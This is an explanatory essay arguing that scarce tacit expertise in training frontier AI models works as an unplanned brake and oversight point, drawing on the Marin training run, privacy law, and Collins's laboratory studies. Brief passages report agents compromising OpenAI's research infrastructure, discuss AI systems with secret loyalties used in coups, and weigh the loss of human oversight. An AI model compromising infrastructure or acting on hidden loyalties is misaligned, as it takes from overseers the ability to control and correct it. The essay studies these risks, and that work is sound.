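# Scarce human expertise as an unplanned brake on AI development

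## The argument in outline, and the terms it uses

Scarce human expertise can slow AI development. Some of the engineering behind the most capable AI models depends on skills that few people have and that newcomers learn slowly, through practice or from someone who already has them. Projects have to wait for those people. Because they do the work, they also see what their employer is building, and they can object to it or quit. Nobody designed this constraint as a safety measure, and it may be disappearing, since AI systems now do a growing share of the same engineering.

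A training run that went wrong in the summer of 2025 illustrates the skill in question. The Marin project, which started at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, was building a language model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), by June the team had shrunk to one full-time research engineer, with a few doctoral students advising when their dissertations allowed. At each training step, the system measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text, an error called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly. The loss normally drifts downward, but Marin's repeatedly spiked and recovered, and around step 70,000 the spikes became persistent.

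Marin worked in public, and outsiders who looked at the loss curves disagreed about them. By Marin's account, some said the run was doomed, some hedged, and some found the spikes acceptable. The team limited how far any one step could move the parameters, then reduced unusually large updates and, on a tip from the researcher Luca Soldaini, skipped suspicious ones. The spikes continued, and by step 80,000 no limit on the size of updates could prevent them. Rebuilding the records of the optimizer, the procedure that computes each update, stopped the spikes for only a few thousand steps. Switching to a different optimizer also failed. QK-Norm, a change to the model's design that rescales certain numbers inside the model before it compares them, finally worked. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the spikes disappeared.

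The remedy, QK-Norm, was already publicly known. The team behind OLMo, another open model, and Google DeepMind had both reported signs that it protects large models against spikes. The Marin team had thought about using it from the start but left it out, because a smaller model and a trial run of a larger one had stayed stable without it. The team could not tell from the published reports whether this run needed it. The case is a modest illustration, because Marin's model was well short of the frontier and the run survived, which the team credits to good tools and stable hardware more than to heroics.

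### How companies make a frontier model

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides their research work into six phases and more than sixty tasks, and warns that the usual split into "pre-training" and "post-training" is too simple. A rough order of events is still enough to show where skilled people are involved.

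The work begins with data. Engineers gather text and code, filter it, split it into tokens and mix the sources in chosen proportions. Some of this know-how is already course material. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teach engineers to draw every batch from a fixed mixture, because a model that reads one source after another tends to forget the earlier ones. Engineers find other faults only when someone notices an odd result. Late in its training run, the Marin team saw its model score about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The engineers found that test questions had got into the training data through an old cached file, in a format that made the model worse at the standard version of the test.

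Then there is the code. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so programmers write software that splits it across thousands of them and keeps them in step. They also write kernels, small programs, each tuned to a particular chip, that do the heavy arithmetic. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, passes on an unnamed practitioner's remark that even Nvidia, with the best kernel engineers in the world, took a long time to optimise for its Blackwell chips. (A reader replied that those engineers had probably worked mostly by hand, so their struggle is a poor guide to what AI can do.)

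Mistakes in this layer can stay hidden for a long time. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (jianyuh, 2025) describes a run at the AI company Hugging Face that had processed a trillion tokens before engineers traced the model's disappointing performance to a bug. Chips that shared the work had all started from the same random seed, when each needed its own, and the team had to start the run again.

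The training run is the long computation, spread across many chips, that produces the model. Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, took 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Developers can do only a few of the biggest runs a year, so an improvement has to be ready in time for one of them, a constraint mentioned in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. Failures are normal at this scale. *L4* (2025), a study of large training jobs, found that 74.1% of failures occurred during the training steps themselves, and that engineers had to examine the logs in detail by hand in 89.9% of cases.

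In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) examined hardware errors that the system itself fails to detect. These errors can look like harmless numerical noise while they damage the model. In their experiments, they limited the harm by using an automatic detector that triggered a repeat of the latest training step, though their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

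So people watch the training run. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* collects remarks by the OpenAI team that trained the model. One member estimated that about half the time something looked really bad and then turned out to be fine, and thought that a lower rate would mean the team was not looking closely enough. The team also investigated a crash that occurred once every hundred or thousand steps, which one member called "very easy to dismiss". Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* mentions a rare fault in a summation routine that silently gave wrong results and took extensive debugging to isolate.

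The run produces a model that predicts text. Further training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent, which is a model that carries out multi-step work with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the system rewards the model for good results. Testers then measure what the model can do and how it behaves, staff try it out inside the company, and managers decide whether to release it. Staff sometimes notice problems that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured and that came up in limited internal use, after which OpenAI paused access to the model. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI writes that people at the company still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" and that a failure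 at any one part of the process can hold up all the rest.

### Knowledge, brakes and safeguards

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can store and pass on in words, symbols, diagrams or code, such as the recipe for QK-Norm, which anyone can download. Tacit knowledge is skill or understanding that nobody has written down, or that nobody can, and that people learn by practice or from someone who has it. An engineer's sense of which spike to worry about is a likely example. Some tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes published research in its introduction for leaving out the 2 a.m. debugging sessions. It then records some of what its team learned in theirs, which makes that part of their tacit knowledge explicit.

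An incidental brake is something that slows or limits an activity although nobody put it there for that purpose, such as a shortage of chips or of engineers who can rescue a failing run. A designed safeguard is a rule, review or technical barrier that someone set up to prevent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It deliberately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it tightened its controls. An incidental brake can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, whereas an organisation generally knows when it gives up a designed safeguard, because someone has to repeal the rule or switch off the barrier.

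An oversight point is a step at which a person sees what is happening and could question or stop it. Marin's engineers were at such a point when they traced the odd mathematics score to its source, though nobody had appointed them as inspectors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the process of AI development and exercising informed control over it. The paper uses "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight development needs and how much it gets.

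### Delay, sight and refusal

A scarce expert may provide time, a witness, and the power to withhold work. These often occur together, but each can occur alone, as the case of a man who wants a copy of someone else's key can illustrate.

If the only key cutter in town is away until Thursday, the man has to wait, and the owner may change the lock in the meantime. This is delay, since nobody has looked at the key or turned the man down. Suppose instead that the cutter is in and copies the key on the spot, but notices a tag on it with a neighbour's address. This is sight alone, since the man loses no time, but the cutter now knows about the key and may tell the neighbour. Or suppose that the cutter refuses to serve the man because they quarrelled last year, and never looks at the key. The man crosses the road to a second cutter, who copies it without taking any interest in it, so the first cutter's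 refusal sets him back a minute.

The refusal would have set him back much more if there had been no second cutter. Refusal gets its force from scarcity, but sight does not depend on scarcity in the same way, because whoever does the job witnesses it, however many others could have done it.

The three can also occur separately in AI development. Marin's spikes delayed the team without exposing anything a person might have wanted to object to. The stray test questions involved sight, but nobody at Marin refused anything. A substitute for one of the three may therefore not supply the others. A rule that made every new model wait thirty days before release would supply delay, but it would not require anyone else to look at the work.

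### The argument in five premises

1. Some steps in building a frontier model need know-how that passes slowly from one person to another.
2. Few people can therefore do those steps, which slows development and limits who can attempt it.
3. The people who do them see the work at close range, and can object to it or refuse to do it.
4. AI is taking over these steps.
5. What replaces the people does not supply the delay, sight and refusal that they supplied.

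Conclusion: automation removes a check on AI development that nobody recorded as a check.

Someone who accepts the first four premises can still reject the conclusion by arguing that automatic monitors, outside inspectors or formal rules would detect as much as the engineers did and stop as much as they could have. The conclusion also doesn't imply that the check did much good, because a shortage of engineers delays protective work as well as dangerous work.

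The argument draws on several literatures, and someone who accepts one part of it need not accept the rest. The philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge". The sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists pass on such knowledge when they build lasers, and Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons. Premises 1 and 2 apply it to AI. The idea that difficulty alone can protect people where no rule does has a counterpart in Harry Surden's work on privacy law. Premise 3 relies on the historical record of scientists and engineers who spoke up or walked out.

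The evidence for premise 4 comes mainly from AI developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a counterpart to the Marin story. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two to three days. OpenAI estimated that its agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

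The idea behind premise 5 goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on people who supervise automatic machinery. Among writers on AI, Chan and colleagues come close to it. They warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors and, citing MacAskill and Moorhouse, that a handful of people under few checks could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities. An employee quoted by Anthropic describes a smaller loss of the same kind. Colleagues used to gain "a little mutual awareness" when they helped each other with scripts, but each request to Claude, which is faster, now replaces one to a colleague. Chan and colleagues treat the loss of oversight as a possibility, however, and they also list ways AI could make oversight easier. AI agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which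 would be neither practical nor socially acceptable with human staff.

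## Protections that exist only because something is hard to do

Before courts put their files online, a stranger who wanted someone's financial details from an old lawsuit had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the file and read through hundreds or thousands of pages. The law allowed this, but few people bothered, so the details were fairly safe. Surden (2007) uses this example in *Structural Rights in Privacy* to argue that a good deal of privacy depends on cost and inconvenience. Searchable court websites removed the inconvenience, even though no privacy law was repealed.

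If a shortage of skilled engineers protects anyone from dangerous AI, it does so in much the same way. The legal literature on privacy explains how such protections work and why people tend to notice them late. A related political argument is that rulers and companies have had to treat people tolerably because they needed those people's work.

### Costs that do the work of laws

Surden starts from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's list of four things that regulate behaviour: laws, markets, social norms, and the physical and technical state of the world, which Surden calls structure. All four work by making some conduct harder or less appealing. For instance, a law threatens a penalty, and a fence forces a trespasser to climb.

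A fence is an explicit structural constraint, because somebody put it up to keep people out. A latent structural constraint is a difficulty that follows from the current state of technology, which makes it an incidental brake. When Surden was writing, sequencing a stranger's DNA to learn their disease risks took so many resources that society could do without a law against it.

Surden draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined a person's right by what other people must refrain from doing. A landowner has a right against trespass because everyone else has a duty to stay off the land. Surden reasons that if difficulty or expense reliably keeps others from doing something, and society depends on that barrier in place of a law, the person it protects has something that works like a right, which Surden calls a "constraint-right". A technology that removes the barrier takes the right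 away, much as a repeal would, but without a debate or a vote. Policymakers easily miss the loss because they have little reason to ask what prevents unwanted conduct while it isn't happening.

While they last, these constraints can be stronger than laws. A driver may decide that speeding is worth the risk of a fine, but can't exceed a limit set by the car's computer. But when the barrier goes, the protection can go all at once. Surden's main example is radio-frequency identification (RFID), which uses tiny radio tags that shops can attach to goods. If most goods carried them, someone with a reader could list the contents of a closed briefcase from several feet away. Surden describes the loss as gradual in some places and sudden in others. Both can be true, since an activity can get cheaper for years before many people can afford it.

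Surden's argument fits AI development imperfectly. A shortage of engineers is a weaker barrier than the side of a briefcase, because a rich company can hire the people it needs from a rival. It is more like the paper archive, which a determined searcher could always get through. Surden also writes about obstacles that society relies on to prevent conduct it dislikes, and it is hard to argue that society was relying on a shortage of people who can debug training runs.

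Structural constraints are over-inclusive, meaning they block harmless and useful conduct along with the harmful kind. Paper archives, for example, hindered historians as well as snoops. Surden therefore doesn't recommend restoring every difficulty that technology removes. He suggests asking what a new technology makes easier, which unwanted behaviour the difficulty was holding back, and what else could limit that behaviour without restricting the rest.

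### Two Supreme Court cases

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a law replaced protection that had once come from a practical difficulty. The FBI held rap sheets, which summarise arrests, charges and convictions, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group asked for the rap sheet of Charles Medico, whose family's company the Pennsylvania Crime Commission had described as dominated by organised crime figures. They wanted only matters of public record, and argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in events that were already public.

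The Court ruled against them. It adopted the government's phrase "practical obscurity" and saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary held in one place. It reasoned that the government would not have spent money compiling the summaries if the information had been freely available. It held that the privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act covered a private citizen's rap sheet, even though the exemption did not cover every record summarised in it.

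The ruling had a drawback, because obscurity protects people whose past the public has good reason to examine as well as people with a long-forgotten conviction. The journalists were investigating a company that had allegedly won defence contracts through an improper arrangement with a corrupt congressman. They may have lost little in this instance, since the Justice Department said that it had no record of financial crimes by Medico.

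The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned police who had attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed its movements for four weeks. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* (2012) explains, they split over whether the attachment or the long monitoring made it one. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, relied on the monitoring and observed that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Before GPS trackers made it cheap, four weeks of surveillance would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so the police would have attempted it only in an unusually important investigation.

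The majority relied on the physical attachment, and suggested that a constable hiding in a coach in 1791 might have done something similar. Alito replied that this would have required "either a gigantic coach, a very tiny constable, or both". That difficulty was a latent constraint, since nobody in the eighteenth century needed a rule against surveillance that nobody could carry out.

The majority also answered the argument from cost. It said the Court had never treated mere visual observation as a search, even if watching Jones in the traditional way would have needed a large team. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to turn a practical limit into a right. If the police were always free to follow a car with twenty officers, it isn't obvious why they should need permission to follow it with a device. Justice Sotomayor, who joined the majority but wrote separately, did not think that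 freedom settled the question. She wrote that GPS monitoring evades two ordinary checks on abuse, "limited police resources and community hostility", because it is cheap and secret. A shortage of officers limits how much surveillance the police can do, whatever its purpose. Community hostility requires neighbours who notice the police and object to what they are doing. The low cost of GPS weakens the first check and its secrecy weakens the second, so neighbours could still complain about a device that was cheap but conspicuous.

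### Difficulty kept on purpose

Engineers sometimes put difficulty back. Ohm and Frankle, in *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), collected examples of systems whose designers made them slower or more laborious than they needed to be in order to protect a value such as fairness or trust. The stock exchange IEX sends all orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre in a metal box, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay is there to stop high-frequency traders from exploiting tiny differences in speed to get ahead of other people's orders. (Those traders say that IEX is the one acting unfairly.)

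Ohm and Frankle describe how an iPhone's passcode lock allows four wrong guesses without a penalty, then imposes a wait of one minute after the fifth, five minutes after the sixth, fifteen after the seventh and eighth, and an hour after the ninth. An owner who mistypes the code a couple of times hardly notices, but a thief who has to try thousands of codes can't get in. The delays separate owners from thieves without anyone at Apple checking who is holding the phone.

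Ohm and Frankle present their idea as a continuation of Surden's. Where technology has removed a protective obstacle, a regulator could require an artificial one and adjust it until it does roughly what the old one did. They call one version "a server on Mars", after the minutes a radio signal takes to travel there and back. They suggest that an hour's delay on facial recognition could stop a predator from identifying a child in a playground and using the information to win the child's trust on the spot. Someone labelling old photographs could presumably wait an hour.

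Artificial delays are imperfect too. Some owners will be locked out after mistyping their passcode seven times, and some thieves will guess it on the fifth try. A designer who sees too many such errors can change the settings. But nobody sets the length of an accidental delay, such as the time it takes to find a scarce engineer, and nobody is responsible for checking whom it holds up.

### Needing people and answering to them

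In the political argument, a much larger incidental brake is that rulers have needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and companies have needed workers and customers. This need gives ordinary people some influence even where they have few formal rights. AI that could do their work might remove that influence.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states produce broadly what people want for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to function, which keeps them serving human interests without anyone intending it. They add that this second influence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

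The economic argument is that companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make money by supplying what those workers want to buy. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is now around 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, companies by default stop paying people wages and have less reason to make what people want. Strikes also lose their power when an employer can use AI instead. By the same argument, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented, because it no longer depends on their labour for revenue. Competition drives this process even if no AI system rebels, because companies that insist on close human oversight lose out to those that don't.

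History gives some reason to doubt the first step. Slave economies depended completely on the labour of enslaved people but were hardly accountable to them. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work and survive the consequences, which usually means acting together. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies dependent on human labour have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that such societies still left people some influence and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs.

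Another objection is that the deliberate controls could survive without the economic need for human work. Governments pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because those people vote. Citizens could tax the profits of AI or own shares in it, and use their own AI systems to follow what governments and companies do. The paper argues that each system would put pressure on the others, with companies using their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. That is plausible, but it depends on the relative strength of several forces that nobody has measured under these conditions. Much also depends on how completely AI replaces human work. If a country still needed a tenth of its workforce, those workers might have a great deal of leverage.

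Anyone trying to seize a state illegally has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and some of these people may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The paper also describes two other routes to seizing power. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the military later adopts, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and attack computer networks.

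The need for human helpers has not prevented coups. Plotters have often found enough soldiers, and an army's ability to refuse orders also lets it disobey an elected government. The argument still holds if the need for helpers made coups rarer or easier to defeat, but that is a more modest claim. AI soldiers might also uphold the law more reliably than human ones, if their makers trained them to refuse unlawful orders and outsiders could check that the training had worked. The paper recommends rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and access for more than one party. Unlike the need for helpers, these safeguards would have to be designed, and they would have to be in place before human helpers became unnecessary.

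### Does the brake stop the right things?

An incidental brake protects people only to the extent that it stops harmful projects, and it usually stops harmless ones too. It is selective if it stops a larger share of harmful projects than of harmless ones, and blind if the two shares are equal. If it stops a smaller share of harmful projects, it makes matters worse in one respect, because the projects that continue are more dangerous on average than all the projects attempted.

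A hypothetical pharmacy receives 1,000 prescriptions, 20 of which would seriously harm the patient. The queue is so long that one customer in ten leaves, whatever the prescription. This keeps 2 dangerous prescriptions and 98 harmless ones from being filled. Of the 900 that the pharmacy still fills, 18 are dangerous, so the chance that any one of them is dangerous is still 2%.

Now suppose there is no queue, but the pharmacist has to mix every drug by hand. Mixing a drug requires knowing the dose, so the pharmacist reads every prescription. Say the pharmacist spots and refuses 15 of the 20 dangerous ones, but also refuses 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Then *h* is 75% and *b* is 5%. Of the 936 prescriptions that get through, 5 are dangerous, or about 0.5%.

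A pharmacist who mixes a drug has to read the dose to do it, although that isn't the purpose of mixing. If a factory starts to supply ready-made tablets, the pharmacist can hand them over after a glance at the name. A sensible rule would require a proper check, but a busy pharmacist can skimp on a check that exists only because of a rule.

The pharmacist's selectivity isn't guaranteed either, because it depends on whether the pharmacist can recognise a dangerous dose, cares about it and is willing to lose the sale. A pharmacist who turned customers away out of prejudice would not be screening for danger, and one who took bribes might fill the most dangerous prescriptions. Experts who can see what a project is for and refuse to work on it are able to block harmful projects and allow harmless ones, but whether they do so depends on the person. How often experts with scarce skills have refused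 in practice is a historical question.

Delay can't discriminate in this way, because a queue holds people up regardless of what they are queuing for. It can still have uneven effects. IEX's delay is the same for everyone, but it mainly hurts traders whose methods depend on being microseconds faster. It works because its designers had already identified how the conduct they disliked differed from ordinary trading. A delay can also give somebody else time to look. A long queue at the pharmacy may save a patient, but only if the doctor realises in the meantime that the prescription was wrong.

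High costs also favor the projects that someone will pay the most for. Alito's expensive surveillance team would have gone to the cases the police considered most important, which might not be the ones the public would have chosen. Scarce engineers probably go where employers value them most, so the shortage could easily delay a poorly funded safety project longer than a well-funded dangerous one. If it did, it would fail the test.

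A brake that passes the test may still not be worth having. The careful pharmacist turned away more than three harmless prescriptions for every dangerous one, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a poisoning is than a wasted trip. Even a brake that stops harmful and harmless things alike could be worthwhile if the rare harms were terrible enough. AI requires the same comparison, but the stakes are much harder to estimate.

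How much the scarce engineers can notice about a model depends largely on their work. A programmer who speeds up the arithmetic on a chip may learn almost nothing about what the finished model will be used for, because the arithmetic is much the same in any model. Someone who reads hundreds of a model's answers to find out why a test score changed is better placed to notice that the model has learned something it shouldn't have.

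## What tacit knowledge is and how it passes between people

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell". A carpenter driving in a nail watches the nail and is only dimly aware of the hammer, although the feel of the hammer guides each blow. A beginner who asks how hard to hit won't learn much from the answer. Kimble, who retells this example in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, points out that Polanyi did not treat tacit and explicit knowledge as separate kinds. He thought every formula, map or graph means something only to a person who already has the unspoken understanding needed to read it. Later writers on management divided the two more sharply, which is convenient for companies deciding what to write down.

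If Polanyi was right, skilled people cannot put everything they know in writing, even if they want to. Harry Collins looked for evidence of this in physics laboratories.

### Copying a laser

In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got beyond about half of that. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". It was neither large nor very expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how other laboratories learned to make one. In the summer of 1971 he interviewed, at length, members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He later did the same at five laboratories in North America, including the inventors' laboratory, which he called Origin.

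Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that followed Origin learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between them. Collins counted twelve such links, four of which involved someone working at the other laboratory for a time. In two cases, scientists described failing to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

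Some authors left things out on purpose. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", since a reader who could do it would know as much as the author. Secrecy could therefore also explain the failures, because a franker article might have been enough. But it can't explain what the builders themselves didn't know. One of them had four theories of how the laser worked that contradicted each other.

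*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a detail that the early articles did not convey. The laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Someone working from a circuit diagram would usually stand it on the bench, and the laser would fail because the lead to the upper electrode was too long. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short and helped whether or not they understood why.

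Written instructions could also imply a need for more precision than the laser required. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation between laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 in this case, but they saw each other as competitors.

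Learning through personal contact also used up the time of the few people who could teach. One of the inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and demands for lectures and conference appearances halted the development programme for the whole year. The most advanced British laboratory became harder to approach as enquiries increased.

Collins admits that he chose a favourable case, since the field was new and few of its tricks had yet become part of a physicist's training. His evidence also doesn't show that reading could never be enough. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin with a more sophisticated version, so others could have invented the device independently. Much fuller instructions eventually appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow them first telephoned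 the people who had written them to check that the tolerances were right.

### Measuring sapphire

The quality factor, or Q, of a sapphire crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted material with a high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature, which no Western group could match. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) followed a group at Glasgow University that was trying to match the Moscow results.

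Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and soon afterwards a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow physicists spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of hanging it, without success. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another one, and in mid-June, after a week's work, the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. One member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

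The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber. Any energy that escapes into the thread or its clamp lowers the measured Q. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, but Checkhov used fine Chinese silk, which he greased with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose. Only some people's skin produced suitable grease, and the group began recording in the laboratory notebook whose grease it had used. Checkhov hung the crystal on a very short thread, and he halved the time spent pumping out air by accepting a poorer vacuum until the final runs. The group said the main thing it had learned was patience. Its members used to accept a figure once several runs agreed, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

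Some of this was already in print. The Moscow team's book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, and included a diagram with a very short thread, which a reader could easily assume was not drawn to scale. But nobody could describe the right amount of grease in words, though a Glasgow physicist could judge it from the band the thread left on the crystal.

The visits also created trust. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists believed the Russian results, although they had not seen a high value measured. The care they saw was weak evidence, since a dishonest experimenter can also look careful, but their trust kept them going through months of failure. It also helps to know how hard a skill is to learn, because someone who thinks a person can learn to ride a bicycle in a minute will soon conclude that nobody can ride one. Collins therefore suggested that scientists publish a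 rough record of difficulty, such as how many attempts their first success took and how many they usually need now.

A group could succeed without a visit. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had independently reproduced the Russian results using tungsten wire. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, questions some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them. The two laboratory studies support the fairly modest claim that most of these groups learned through personal contact and that reading alone was rarely enough while the technique was new.

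### When a copy fails

If someone repeats an experiment and it fails, the fault may lie in the method or in how they carried it out. They can usually find out which by trying again until they get the right result. For example, a physicist can see whether a laser they have built produces a beam. If it doesn't, and they know that other people's lasers work, they will look for the mistake in their own.

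The experimenter's regress arises when people disagree about what the right result is. Suppose one laboratory reports gravitational waves much stronger than accepted theory allows, and a second builds a detector and finds nothing. To tell which detector works, the physicists need to know whether such waves exist, but they built the detectors to find that out. More experiments may not settle the disagreement.

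The sapphire dispute was milder, because the Russian claim contradicted no accepted theory and mistakes were much more likely to make a measured Q too low than too high. Even so, the Glasgow group could have given up and announced that it could not confirm the result.

### What could be written down

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective knowledge, as Kiesling, in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, explains.

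Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could in principle write down but haven't because of how they relate to one another. An expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a learner needs to hear. Experts may also do something important without noticing it, like the groups that mounted the capacitor upside down. Writing this knowledge down can take a lot of work. The blog Commoncog notes that researchers who study expert decisions often need weeks or months to set out what one kind of expert knows.

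Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the body. A physicist can write down the mechanics of balance, and an engineer can build a machine that uses them, but a learner can't apply the equations fast enough to stay upright and so still has to practice.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A cyclist on an empty road needs only to balance, but riding in traffic also requires a feel for local conventions that nobody has fully spelled out and that differ from city to city. Taber's review of Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* describes this knowledge as located in society, with individuals feeding on it like parasites. Collins doesn't think anyone could write it down completely, because no list of rules covers every new situation. People acquire it by living or working among those who have it. The 2010 account on the blog Knowledge Problem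 adds that only humans can know the conventions of traffic. That claim is hard to maintain now that driverless taxis carry passengers through busy cities, at least if knowing the conventions means being able to drive by them.

### The economists' reply

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) wrote *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* as a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge. Kimble explains that they thought other writers were calling knowledge tacit when nobody had bothered to write it down. Whether people write it down depends on the effort and expense involved and on what they gain. Somebody has to develop a vocabulary, settle disagreements about it and keep the "codebook" up to date. In a new field, where terms and methods keep changing, this may not be worth the trouble.

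Cowan and colleagues also suspected that observers miss existing codebooks. Members of a research group may know a manual so well that they never open it, except perhaps to settle a dispute. A visiting sociologist who sees no manual in use may conclude that the group's knowledge is tacit. They considered knowledge that people truly can't put into words "not very interesting".

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, objected that this fails to distinguish knowing facts about the world from knowing how to do something. They added that people can rarely write down a whole body of knowledge without losing some of it. Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, used work on the brain and on speech to criticise the sharp division between tacit and codified knowledge. Another objection, which Kimble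 takes from Paul Duguid, is that a reader may need a second codebook to understand the first, and so on without end unless somebody can understand one of them without further explanation.

Both sides may be right about different cases. The advice to hang the crystal on a short thread would have fitted into a sentence, but nobody had written it clearly enough. The look of a well-greased crystal is harder to describe in writing. While the knowledge remains unwritten, a project has to wait for a skilled person whichever explanation is correct, but the explanation affects how long the shortage of experts will slow development. Knowledge that is unwritten only because doing so takes a lot of work will spread when writing it down gets easier. A company may still prefer to leave it in its employees' heads, since competitors can copy a document more easily than a team.

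Collins and Thorne accept that people eventually explain much relational knowledge, as physicists did with the capacitor, but argue that an advancing science keeps producing new unwritten tricks as it explains the old ones. A complete manual for last year's laser might therefore be of limited help with this year's.

### Machines that practise

The inventors of the TEA laser had no teacher and developed it by trial and error, although other people had assured them that it could not work. A machine that makes many attempts, and receives a signal when one goes better than another, could acquire a skill in a similar way without anyone putting that skill into words. Each attempt must take little enough time and money to repeat, and there must be a reliable way to recognise success. The experimenter's regress describes situations in which the second condition fails.

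Collins and Thorne concede that machines could contribute to what they call hypernormal science, because machines can practise a game with fixed rules far longer than any human. Researchers in a hypernormal field agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Collins and Thorne consider molecular biology an example. They are more doubtful about fields in which experts still have to decide what deserves attention. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists chose not to study it, because they had never heard of the author or the journal, or because the style seemed wrong. Physicists learn to make such judgements largely by talking in small groups, and language models, which learn mainly from text, don't take part in those conversations. Collins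 and Thorne accept that a model could learn from speech, but they think it would need to be exposed to it in an orderly way, much as an apprentice is.

Collins and Thorne tested their view in April 2025 with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which holds a car and the others goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. Their version is set after an apocalypse. All 20 language models they asked advised switching. The ten people whose answers they kept all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat.

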